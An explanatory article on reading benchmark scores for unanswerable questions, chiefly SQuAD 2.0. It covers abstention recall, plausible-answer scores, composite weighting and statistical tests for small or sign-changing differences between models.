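# Reading benchmark scores on unanswerable questions: what a gain on plausible answers does and does not show

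## How benchmarks ask and score unanswerable questions

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, used to compare language models. Some benchmarks include questions that have no right answer, to see whether a model declines to answer or makes something up. In SQuAD 2.0, which set the pattern for this kind of test, the question writers also marked a plausible wrong answer to each unanswerable question. Researchers can therefore count how often a model declines and how often it gives the marked wrong answer.

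Small differences on unanswerable questions are hard to interpret. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on signals from a stronger and a weaker model, then tested it on SQuAD 2.0. It correctly declined to answer 71.59% of the 5,945 unanswerable questions, against 69.86% for the best competing training method, a gap of 1.73 percentage points or about 103 questions. The model may be better at noticing that a text lacks an answer. It may also have become more reluctant to answer any question, or learned some quirk in how the unanswerable questions are worded. A second training run might also erase the difference.

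A question is answerable if a reader could get the correct answer from the material or knowledge that the benchmark assumes. It is unanswerable if the benchmark counts abstention as the only right response. Abstaining means declining to give a definite answer, for example by responding "the passage does not say".

### How SQuAD 2.0 came about

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the first version of *SQuAD*, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, from English Wikipedia. They sampled 536 of the 10,000 top-ranked articles, extracted 23,215 paragraphs and paid crowdworkers to write questions about them. Every answer had to be a span, a run of words taken straight from the paragraph. Since the paragraph always contained a correct answer, a system could do well by picking the span that looked most related to the question, without checking that the text supported the answer.

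Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, removed that guarantee. They combined the existing questions (by then SQuAD 1.1) with 53,775 new ones about the same paragraphs that the paragraphs do not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these too, up to five per paragraph, with the old questions on screen as inspiration. The instructions suggested altering an old question. For example, a question about how the United Nations Development Programme defines decentralization could become one about how the local government defines it, when the paragraph mentions the local government but does not attribute any definition to it. The worker then highlighted a phrase in the paragraph that might pass for the answer. This phrase is called the plausible answer, and it is wrong but of the right type.

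The new questions had to be relevant to the paragraph, because otherwise a system could pick out the unanswerable ones by counting the words they shared with it. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible answer, such as the name of a company if the question asked which company began in 1992. Otherwise, a system could look for a phrase of the right type and abstain whenever it found none.

One example comes from an article on the Endangered Species Act. The paragraph lists earlier measures: the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph never names the treaty, and the plausible answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act". That answer names a legal measure and appears next to the treaty in the list, and only the grammar of the sentence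 rules it out.

Unanswerable questions written by hand were much harder than machine-made ones. Rajpurkar and colleagues built two sets with machine-made unanswerable questions, one by pairing questions with other paragraphs from the same article and one by swapping names, numbers and antonyms according to rules. The best system scored 83.0 and 89.6 on those sets, but 67.6 on the development set of SQuAD 2.0, where people wrote the unanswerable questions. Because difficulty varies this much, an abstention rate on one benchmark does little to predict the rate on another.

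### The scoring rule

Answerable questions have two standard scores. Exact match gives 1 if the response is identical to a reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the response's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the response). Suppose the reference is "Bald Eagle Protection Act" and a system returns "Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940". Exact match is 0. Precision is 4/6 and recall is 4/4, so F1 is 0.8.

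On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any other response scores 0, under both exact match and F1. The plausible answer therefore scores the same as a random phrase.

The headline number is a composite score, meaning that it averages results on answerable and unanswerable questions. The public development set has 11,873 questions from 35 articles, and 5,945 of the questions are unanswerable. The test set, which Stanford keeps private for official scoring, has 8,862 questions, 4,332 of them unanswerable. Because abstaining earns credit on nearly half the test questions, a system that abstains on every question scores 48.9 F1 on the test set without reading anything.

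A composite score can also hide a loss on the answerable questions. Hou and colleagues report an exact match of 72.09 over all questions for their model, against 71.43 for the competing method with the best abstention rate. On 11,873 questions, that is a lead of about 78 exact matches. If the abstention rate is a share of the unanswerable questions, as its name suggests, their model correctly abstained about 103 more times than the competing method. It must therefore have scored about 25 fewer exact matches on the answerable questions, so its whole lead comes from abstaining.

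### First results, and what happened next

Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three existing systems. The best, DocQA with ELMo word representations, had scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 but scored 66.3 when trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0. That was closer to the score for always abstaining than to the human score of 89.5. To calculate the human score, they took the majority answer from an average of 4.8 crowdworkers per question and broke ties in favor of an answer over an abstention.

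Systems have since closed that gap. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, reports that they passed human performance in March 2019, ten months after the first results. The first system on Stanford's leaderboard to beat people on both scores was an ensemble built on Google's BERT model, which scored 89.474 F1 against 89.452 for people. The leaderboard's top entry, from June 2021, scored 93.214.

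Researchers still use the benchmark. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) tested current general-purpose models on 10,000 questions from the development set. Without special training for the task, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.21 exact match and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 86.66. A Llama 3.3 70B model that they trained for the task reached 94.24. They also published the counts behind those scores, which are more useful here than the scores.

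### Six things that can happen

A model can answer an answerable question correctly, answer it incorrectly or abstain. On an unanswerable question, it can give the plausible answer, give some other answer or abstain. The table shows these outcomes with counts from Sekharan and colleagues, who did not separate plausible answers from other answers.

| Question | Response | Credit | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
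|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 | 3,937 | 4,220 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 by exact match, sometimes more by F1 | 888 | 599 |
| Answerable | Abstention | 0 | 165 | 171 |
| Unanswerable | Abstention | 1 | 4,584 | 4,446 |
| Unanswerable | Plausible answer | 0 | 426, with the row below | 564, with the row below |
| Unanswerable | Other answer | 0 | see above | see above |

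Gemini leads Claude by 145 exact matches because it matched 283 more references on answerable questions but answered 138 more unanswerable ones. Someone who cares mostly about avoiding invented answers would prefer Claude, even though Gemini has the higher composite score.

Exact match counts a good paraphrase as wrong, and generative models paraphrase a lot. Sekharan and colleagues had another language model judge the non-matching answers to answerable questions. Under a strict cut-off, it accepted 35.5% of Claude's and 41.2% of Gemini's as equivalent in meaning to a reference answer. These are one model's judgments, but they suggest that part of Gemini's lead on answerable questions is due to wording.

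Several rates follow from the six counts:

- Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. It is 91.5% for Claude and 88.7% for Gemini.
- Over-abstention means abstaining on an answerable question. Both models do it on a little over 3% of them.
- Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining, here 52.5% for Claude and 53.8% for Gemini. About half would be ideal on this set.
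- The plausible-answer score is the share of all unanswerable questions on which the model gives the recorded plausible answer.
- The conditional match rate is the share of a model's answers to unanswerable questions that match the plausible answer, with abstentions left out.

The last two are easy to confuse. For example, a hypothetical model might abstain on 600 of 1,000 unanswerable questions, give the plausible answer on 200 and give some other answer on 200. Its plausible-answer score would be 20% (200 of all 1,000 questions), and its conditional match rate would be 50% (200 of the 400 it answered). Rajpurkar and colleagues found a conditional match rate of roughly half for their systems and for people. The benchmark counts every plausible answer as an error, so a higher plausible-answer score is not an improvement in the ordinary sense.

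The counts also depend on how abstention is defined. Sekharan and colleagues treated an empty answer field as an abstention, which a program can check. Chatbots reply in sentences, which are harder to classify. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), describes partial abstention, where a model says that it can't answer and then guesses anyway. *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) that includes SQuAD 2.0, counts expressions of uncertainty and some partial answers as abstentions, and uses a language model to identify them. That model was right on 88% of a hand-labeled sample. With a 12% error rate, a gain of one or two points could come from the judge's mistakes, unless they fall evenly on the models being compared.

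### Thresholds and discrimination

The systems of 2018 each estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable and abstained when the estimate passed a cut-off. Rajpurkar and colleagues set each system's cut-off to give the best F1 on the development set. This cut-off amounts to an answering threshold, the level of confidence above which a system answers.

Raising the threshold makes a system abstain more often on both unanswerable and answerable questions, so abstention recall and over-abstention both rise. The system's reading of the text does not change, and neither does its discrimination, which is how well its signal separates answerable from unanswerable questions regardless of the threshold. A model that assigned its confidence at random would have no discrimination, but it could still reach any abstention recall up to 100% with a high enough threshold.

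Current chatbots usually have no explicit threshold for answering that a user can see. But a prompt or further training can make them more or less likely to answer, and this may affect scores in much the same way as changing a threshold.

### Reasons a question has no answer

In SQuAD 2.0, a question is unanswerable because the passage doesn't contain the answer. The whale treaty presumably had a name, which a historian of whaling could supply, but the correct response is still to abstain because the task is to answer from the paragraph. Other datasets create a similar gap by removing evidence. *MuSiQue* questions require facts from several documents, and *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes a version with one of those documents missing. Questions of this type may become answerable with a better text. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) has a category, "retrieval miss",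 for valid questions paired with documents that don't contain the answer.

Nobody can answer some questions, such as those about unsolved problems or future events, and a longer passage would not help. Others rest on a false premise. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* gives the example of a search query asking which Harry Potter movie came out in 2008, when none did. To correct the user, a model has to know that there wasn't one that year, and caution alone doesn't supply that knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues add questions whose answers may have changed since the model was trained, questions of opinion, and questions where the user's intention is unclear.

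Benchmarks usually give all kinds of unanswerable question the same label. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) criticized SQuAD 2.0 for this, arguing that a system might need to handle different kinds differently. The distinction also matters when reading scores, because if a model got better at catching false premises but no better at noticing when a passage lacks the answer, its average over both would still rise.

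Some questions have an answer that the model being tested doesn't know. Most benchmarks class these questions as answerable, so an honest "I don't know" counts as over-abstention. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable, with no separate class for these questions. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, built a benchmark that separates them. A model can answer, report that the question itself lacks a definite answer, or report that the question is beyond its abilities. The questions in that last group differ from model to model and can't be labeled in advance, so Ren and colleagues define the group as the answerable questions that each model fails to solve.

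Models score very differently on the two kinds of recognition. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 out of 100 at identifying questions without a definite answer and 29.0 at recognizing its own limits. Qwen3-8B, without its step-by-step "thinking" mode, scored 69.8 and 4.0. SQuAD 2.0 supplies a passage with every question, so it mostly tests whether a model can tell when the passage doesn't contain the answer. High abstention recall on SQuAD 2.0 is therefore weak evidence that a model will admit it doesn't know an answer when it must rely on memory alone.

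## What the scoring arithmetic allows a plausible-answer score to mean

The same response to an unanswerable question can score differently depending on the measure. For the question about the 1937 whaling treaty, where the plausible answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", three possible responses would score as follows.

| Response | Ordinary score | Conditional match rate | Plausible-answer score |
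|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 1 | left out | 0 |
| "Bald Eagle Protection Act" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Migratory Bird Conservation Act" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The benchmark's ordinary score, averaged over the unanswerable questions, is the abstention recall. A perfect reader would get 100% on abstention recall and 0% on the plausible-answer score, which treats the tempting wrong answer as the correct one. A "gain on unanswerable questions" could therefore be good or bad, depending on which score rose.

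### The ordinary score

If every question in a test is unanswerable, the ordinary score is a count of abstentions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used 100 questions from *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with no supporting text. Abstention was the right response to each one, so the percentage correct equaled the percentage of responses beginning with "ABSTAIN", and a program that always printed that word would score 100%.

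Some real models behave much like that program. In *VisionTrap* (2025), a test with questions about images, LLaVA had the highest abstention rate of the four models tested on unanswerable questions, at 0.967, but it labeled almost all questions unanswerable, including those with answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. Llama 3.1 8B made something up in 7.3% of cases and Gemma 3 in 73.3%. Models that abstained often on invented concepts also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones, so part of that gap probably comes from how readily each model answers questions in general.

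One partial remedy is to ask each question twice. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, includes the right option in one version of each question and replaces it with another wrong option in the second. Abstaining is correct only in the second version, so the change in abstention rate between versions is more informative than either rate alone. The benchmark counts every wrong choice in the second version as the same error, however tempting the option was.

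### How often people and systems gave the plausible answer

Rajpurkar and colleagues tested whether their plausible answers worked as distractors. They compared three systems' answers to unanswerable development-set questions with the marked phrases, counting only the questions each system had answered. They did the same for the crowdworkers' answers. The first two columns below give the results, and the last gives each system's F1 on the whole development set.

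| | Exact match with plausible answer | F1 with plausible answer | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 48.6 | 63.0 | 62.6 |
| DocQA | 55.0 | 69.9 | 64.8 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 54.9 | 69.2 | 67.6 |
| People | 46.4 | 60.6 | 89.0 |

A paragraph contains hundreds of possible phrases, so choosing the marked one about half the time is far above chance. The plausible answers evidently work as distractors.

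The match rates don't rank the systems by ability, though. People have by far the highest overall score and the lowest match rate, but the weakest system has the next-lowest match rate. Adding ELMo raised DocQA's overall F1 by 2.8 points but barely changed its match rate.

Each system's conditional match rate is calculated only on the questions where that system failed to abstain, so different systems' rates come from different sets of questions. If a system learns to recognize the easy unanswerable questions, its remaining mistakes may be on questions where the plausible answer is especially tempting, and its rate could rise even though the system has improved.

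Kamfonas and Alon (2022), in *What Can Secondary Predictions Tell Us?*, ran into a similar problem. They took the questions that a model got wrong and measured how far down its ranked list of candidates the correct response came. During training, the near misses became correct and dropped out of the calculation, leaving the harder failures. They acknowledged that this made it difficult to decide whether it was better for the correct response to come nearer the top or further down.

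The same caution applies to accuracy figures that leave out abstentions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calculates its abstaining method's accuracy only on the questions that method answers, while the two baseline methods have to answer all 817 questions in the main test. Skipping the hard questions would raise the abstaining method's accuracy even if its answers to the rest were no better.

### Plausible answers as training targets

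There appears to be no published table of SQuAD 2.0 model scores that counts the plausible answers as correct. The closest published work uses those answers in training.

In *Read + Verify*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018) built a system with a reader that proposes an answer to every question and a verifier that checks whether the text supports it. The reader had to propose answers even to unanswerable questions, so they trained it to treat the plausible answers to those questions as correct. They still scored the finished system in the ordinary way.

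Without this part of the training, the reader's exact match on answerable questions fell from 72.6 to 71.3, while its accuracy at detecting unanswerable questions fell only from 73.1 to 72.8. Practice on plausible answers seems to have helped mostly with finding answers in the text. The evidence is weak, however, because the two effects were only 0.5 and 0.3 points when the reader also used ELMo.

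*U-Net* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2018) trained an extra component to locate the plausible answers and removed it before testing. Without that training, F1 on the development set fell from 74.0 to 72.9. Removing the model's special "no answer" position and training it to point to the plausible answer instead lowered the score by 2.6 points. The plausible answers were therefore useful as an additional training signal but a poor substitute for learning to abstain. *BERT++* (Yuan, 2019), a Stanford course project, also trained a reader on plausible answers but reported only the ordinary scores.

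What follows is therefore a derivation from the definitions, with no published plausible-answer scores to check it against.

### The formula

Let *a* be a model's abstention recall and *m* its conditional match rate, both written as fractions. Out of N unanswerable questions, the model abstains on aN and answers (1 − a)N. A fraction m of those answers match the plausible answer, so there are (1 − a) × m × N matches. Dividing by N gives the plausible-answer score:

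P = (1 − a) × m

A reader that abstains on every unanswerable question has a = 1, so P = 0. P is also about 0 for a program that always returns the first word of the passage, because m is close to 0 even though a = 0, so P can't distinguish the ideal reader from this useless program.

If SQuAD 2.0 were rescored with the plausible answers as the correct ones, a perfect reader could get a lower composite score than a system that never abstained. The perfect reader would get full credit on the 5,928 answerable questions in the development set and none on the rest, for a total of 49.9. The other system would get about 70 if it scored 85 on the answerable questions and matched 55% of the plausible answers.

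P sets an upper limit on the abstention rate a. Since m can't exceed 1, P can't exceed 1 − a, so a model with a plausible-answer score of 30% must have answered at least 30% of the unanswerable questions. A low P doesn't show how often the model abstained, because the model might have given other wrong answers instead.

Based on counts from Sekharan and colleagues, two recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, can have plausible-answer scores of at most 8.5% and 11.3%, respectively. If half of their answers matched the plausible answers, as roughly half did for the 2018 systems, the scores would be 4.3% and 5.6%. Gemini's score would be higher only because it answered more of the unanswerable questions.

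### Gains and losses from the same change

Here are three hypothetical models, each tested on 1,000 unanswerable questions. Models B and C are retrained versions of Model A.

| Model | Abstentions | Answers | Plausible answers | Conditional match rate | Plausible-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 400 | 220 | 55% | 22% |
| B | 500 | 500 | 265 | 53% | 26.5% |
| C | 650 | 350 | 210 | 60% | 21% |

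Model B scores 4.5 points higher than A only because it abstains less. Its answers match the plausible answer slightly less often than A's do. If it had given only 400 answers at its 53% match rate, it would have scored 21.2%, slightly below A. Its ordinary score is 50%, down from A's 60%.

Model C's plausible-answer score is a point lower than A's, even though C abstains correctly on 50 more questions. With only 350 answers, C would have needed a match rate of about 62.9% to equal A's score. Ranked by plausible-answer score, the models are in the order B, A, C, the reverse of their order by ordinary score.

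The same training effect can also raise one model's score and lower another's. C's abstention rate and match rate are each five percentage points higher than A's. Those two changes lowered A's plausible-answer score, but they would raise the score of a Model D that starts with 20% abstention and a 40% match rate from 32% to 33.75%.

This happens because the two factors are multiplied together. Extra abstentions remove more matches when the match rate is high, as it is for A. A higher match rate adds more matches when the model answers many questions, as D does. So a training method can raise one model's plausible-answer score and lower another's without affecting their abilities in opposite ways.

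How often models answer probably varies much more than the match rate. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and told eleven models that they could say none of the options was right. The models still chose a wrong option between 12% and 97.5% of the time. The four match rates that Rajpurkar and colleagues reported range only from 46.4% to 55.0%. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models are very different, but it suggests that a table of plausible-answer scores would mostly rank models by how often they answer.

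When Hu and colleagues added a verifier to their reader, answers to unanswerable questions rose from 10.2% to 11.8% of all questions, and correct abstentions fell from 39.9% to 38.2%. If those answers matched the plausible answers at the same rate as before, the plausible-answer score would have risen by about 16% of its starting value. Overall exact match still rose from 66.9 to 68.5 because the system answered more of the answerable questions correctly.

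Counts of ordinary wrong answers have the same problem. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each correctly described 38.80% of the entities in its questions. Llama was wrong on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%. The wrong answers alone would make Gemma seem to know much less, although it got just as many right.

### When the model has to answer

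The plausible-answer score is much easier to interpret if a model must answer every question. Then a = 0 and P = m, and every model is scored on the same questions. The score measures how well the model finds a phrase of the right type in the passage. It can't measure whether the model detects that a question is unanswerable, because the model has no way to indicate that.

Models trained only on answerable questions are already in this position. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) reports that a model trained on SQuAD 1.1 gets all the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 wrong. Two such models would both have an ordinary score of 0 on these questions even if their reading skills differed, but their plausible-answer scores could differ.

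In an example from Kamfonas and Alon, the passage states that photosynthesis drives the oxygen cycle and lists three oxygen reservoirs: the atmosphere, the biosphere and the lithosphere. The question is which reservoir drives the cycle, and none does. A small BERT model answered "photosynthesis" with near certainty. A larger BERT model abstained, but "photosynthesis" was its second choice, so it would have given the same answer if abstention had been ruled out.

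Suppose the question's writer had marked "photosynthesis" as the plausible answer. The small model would earn a point and the larger one would not, although both ranked it highest. Both would earn the point if they had to answer.

Another large BERT model in the same comparison also abstained, but its second choice was the list of the three reservoirs. That is arguably a better wrong answer than "photosynthesis", which isn't a reservoir, but it would score zero if the writer had marked "photosynthesis". So even when every model has to answer, the score partly measures whether a model picks the same wrong answer as the writer.

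SQuAD 2.0 marks one phrase as the plausible answer to each unanswerable question, though there may be several good candidates. *Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful* (2025), a dataset of plausible wrong answers, gives an example of one question with ten such answers, each scored for how likely it appears to be correct. The highest plausible-answer score a skilled reader could reach on SQuAD 2.0 is unknown but probably well below 100%.

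People seem to be reasonably good at predicting which mistakes a model is likely to make. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, a person marked the strongest wrong answers in advance. Models gave those answers a higher probability than the true one about two-thirds of the time. The questions all have true answers, so the parallel with unanswerable questions is only partial.

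Skill at finding phrases may also help a model classify questions as answerable or unanswerable. When Sun and colleagues trained their model only on this classification, its accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 80.2% when they also trained it to find answers. But exact match on finding answers fell from 77.2 to 75.3 when they added the classification task. A higher plausible-answer score from a model that must answer is therefore at most weak evidence that the model would abstain when a question has no answer.

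### Composite scores and the mix of questions

A composite score depends on how many unanswerable questions the benchmark happens to contain. If K is a model's score on answerable questions, a its abstention recall and u the share of questions that are unanswerable, then the composite is

S = (1 − u) × K + u × a

Suppose Model E scores 80 on answerable questions and 60 on unanswerable ones, while Model F scores 72 and 70. On an even mix, E averages 70 and F averages 71. If only 10% of the questions people actually ask are unanswerable, E averages 78 and F averages 71.8, so F goes from leading by one point to trailing by 6.2. The two models tie when 44.4% of the questions are unanswerable.

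Published benchmarks fall on both sides of that line. SQuAD 2.0 has about twice as many answerable as unanswerable questions in its training set, but roughly equal numbers in its development and test sets. The AbstentionBench sample in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* has 3,678 unanswerable prompts out of 8,220. *CREPE* (2022) found that 25% of questions in online forums contain false presuppositions. That is only a rough guide to the share of unanswerable questions in ordinary use, since questions can be unanswerable for other reasons. *CREPE* also argues that a system can answer questions with false presuppositions by correcting the presupposition.

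| Mix of questions | Unanswerable | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical everyday use | 10% | 78.0 | 71.8 |
| Online forums, counting only false presuppositions | 25% | 75.0 | 71.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 training set | 33.4% | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| AbstentionBench sample | 44.7% | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 test set | 48.9% | 70.2 | 71.0 |

Someone might still prefer F for everyday use if invented answers do enough harm. If 10% of questions are unanswerable, F becomes the better choice when answering one of them is more than 7.2 times as bad as an error on an answerable one.

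*PeerQA* (2025), a set of questions about scientific papers taken from peer reviews, provides a real example. It has 383 answerable and 112 unanswerable questions, and one of its tests measures whether a model attempts the answerable ones and abstains on the others. When the context for a Llama 3 8B model grew from 10 passages to 20, the share of answerable questions it attempted fell from 40.0% to 24.8%, and the share of unanswerable questions it abstained on rose from 74.1% to 88.4%.

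Overall accuracy fell from 47.7% to 39.2% with the longer context because most questions were answerable. If half had been unanswerable, the two settings would have scored almost the same, at 57.0% and 56.6%. If 60% had been unanswerable, the longer context would have scored 2.5 points higher.

Some researchers fix the weights instead. *ChatQA* (2024) takes the plain average of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions. The score therefore doesn't depend on how many questions of each kind the dataset has, but it assumes both kinds matter equally. The metric also counts any attempt at an answerable question as correct, even if the answer is wrong. A model that always abstains therefore gets 50%, as does one that always answers. *ChatQA* compares its average to F1, but F1 is a harmonic mean, and a harmonic mean of the same two accuracies would give both models 0.

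Readers also can't infer the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions from the benchmark's name. *Birdie* (2024) reports results for "SQuAD V2" on the answerable questions only, so u is 0 and abstention can only lower the score. A transformer trained with the Birdie method gave a response containing a correct answer on 73.7% of those questions. That figure can't be compared with an ordinary SQuAD 2.0 score.

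## When a small or sign-changing difference is noise

A model's score depends partly on which questions the benchmark happens to contain. If the crowdworkers had written 5,945 other unanswerable questions of the same kind, every model would have scored slightly differently. The standard error measures how large that variation typically is. For a proportion p measured on n independent questions, it is

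SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a plausible-answer score of 22% on 5,945 questions, the standard error is √(0.22 × 0.78 / 5,945) = 0.0054, or about 0.5 percentage points. A breakdown by question type might leave only 150 questions in one group, and the standard error for the same score would then be 3.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 20.9% to 23.1% on the full set and from 15.4% to 28.6% on the group of 150.

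Many published scores come with no measure of uncertainty. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) criticize the habit of reporting accuracy and F1 this way.

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the claim. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. A claim that a model has become better at reading is about the wider population, so it has to account for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

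### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models both score about 22% and their results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.54, or 0.76 points. This estimate is usually too large, because both models answered the same questions and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences.

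When each question scores 0 or 1, the usual paired test is McNemar's, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard way to compare two classifiers. It uses only the questions on which the models' results differ. Suppose that after retraining, a model newly gives the plausible answer on 300 of the 5,945 questions and stops giving it on 260. The score has risen by 40 questions, or 0.67 points, and

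z = (300 − 260) / √(300 + 260) = 40 / 23.7 = 1.69

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so this one is not significant. If the retraining had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time. The paired standard error is 0.40 points, roughly half the unpaired figure, and the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to +1.5 points.

The two totals alone aren't enough to tell whether the difference is noise. If 150 questions had changed one way and 110 the other, the difference would still be 0.67 points, but z would be 2.48.

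Few papers publish these counts, but Wang (2025) gives a rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. When each model answers every question once, the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's own score. By this rule, the gap of 1.73 points in abstention recall between Hou and colleagues' model and its closest rival has a standard error of about 0.58 points. The gap is therefore about three standard errors, which would be convincing if the questions were independent.

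### Questions from the same article

The questions are not independent. All 5,945 come from 35 articles, an average of 170 per article. Rajpurkar and colleagues also gave each crowdworker a whole article, so one person's habits can affect many of its questions. A model that does poorly on an article's subject, or on one worker's style, will get a batch of questions wrong together.

Survey statisticians measure the effect with a formula from Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language-model tests. If each group has n questions and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

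design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

With 170 questions per article and an assumed correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 4.4. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 4.4, so it roughly doubles, and the 5,945 questions are worth about as much as 1,360 independent ones. The next table shows how the results change with the assumed correlation. Its last column applies the same correlation to the differences between the two models in the McNemar example.

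| Correlation within an article | Standard error multiplied by | Standard error of a 22% score | z for 300 against 260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.54 points | 1.69 |
| 0.005 | 1.4 | 0.73 points | 1.24 |
| 0.02 | 2.1 | 1.12 points | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 3.1 | 1.65 points | 0.55 |

At a correlation of 0.02, Hou and colleagues' gap shrinks from about 3.0 standard errors to 1.4.

Only question-by-question results can show whether a correlation of 0.02 is realistic. Miller names SQuAD among the benchmarks that need this correction but gives figures for others. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points once Miller allowed for the grouping, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 within a passage. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only about 10%. These figures are for single models' scores. Subtracting one model's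 results from another's removes some of the variation shared by questions on the same passage, so the correlation between the differences could be much lower.

Even a corrected standard error may be somewhat too small for SQuAD 2.0. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for the correction to work well, and grouping by article gives only 35 in the development set and 28 in the test set. Grouping by paragraph would give many more, but it assumes that paragraphs from the same article are unrelated.

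Repeating a test creates groups too. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, collected 468 paired results for each model by running 36 tasks 13 times each. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes. The original plan had treated the pairs as independent, so its estimate of the smallest effect the study could detect no longer applied.

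### When the sign changes

Suppose researchers apply a training method to six models, and the plausible-answer score changes by +1.1, −0.4, +0.6, −0.9, +0.2 and −0.3 points. The mean is 0.05 and its standard error, calculated from the spread of the six values, is 0.30. With so few values, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.7 to +0.8. The average effect could be zero or half a point in either direction. The interval may also be too narrow, because it treats the six results as independent although all six models answered the same questions.

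The method may have no effect, in which case the signs are due to chance. It may instead help some models and harm others. Gelman and Carlin (2014) point out in *Beyond Power Calculations* that a small effect can be positive in one population and negative in another, and the same could be true of models of different sizes. Or the method may raise both abstention recall (a) and the conditional match rate (m), which change the plausible-answer score in opposite directions.

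Cochran's Q tests whether the effects differ between models by comparing their spread with the spread that sampling error alone would produce. It is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by the squared standard error of a single difference. For these six values, the sum is 2.66. If each difference has a standard error of 0.40 points, as in the McNemar example, Q is 16.6. Under chance alone, Q would average about 5 and exceed 11.1 only 5% of the time, so the effect seems to vary from model to model. But if grouping by article raises the standard error to 0.83 points, Q is only 3.9, and chance alone could explain the changes of sign.

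A high Q could still come from the luck of a training run. Wang compared models that differed only in their random training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance sampling of questions would explain. McNemar's test can therefore show that two trained models differ without showing that the training method caused it. (Answers also vary between runs of one unchanged model, by amounts that Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, treats as a noise floor.)

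Training each model several times with different seeds, both with and without the method, can help show whether the difference is noise. If the model that gained 1.1 points keeps gaining and the one that lost 0.9 keeps losing, the effect depends on the model. If the signs change from seed to seed, it probably doesn't.

Opposing components require a different check, looking at a and m separately. For example, abstention recall might rise in all six models while the plausible-answer score rises in three and falls in three. If the method did nothing and the six results were independent, the changes in abstention recall would all have the same sign only 1 time in 32. In this example, the method would have a consistent effect that the plausible-answer score does not show.

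A difference that isn't statistically significant isn't necessarily zero. Miller compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three tests. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH (standard error 0.7) and trails by 3.1 on HumanEval (2.1) and by 2.7 on MGSM (1.7). Miller concludes that only the MATH result stands out from noise, which is true of each test taken separately. But Q, with each test weighted by its precision, is 12.9, and if the true difference were the same on all three tests, Q would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time. Galleon's advantage therefore appears to vary between the tests, and the two negative results shouldn't be dismissed.

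### Reporting only the gains

Even if the method did nothing, at least one of six independent changes would be positive 98% of the time, and at least one would be statistically significant, in either direction, 26% of the time. The three positive changes in the six-model example average 0.63 points, about 13 times the average of all six, so a paper that reported only those three would seem to show a modest, repeatable gain.

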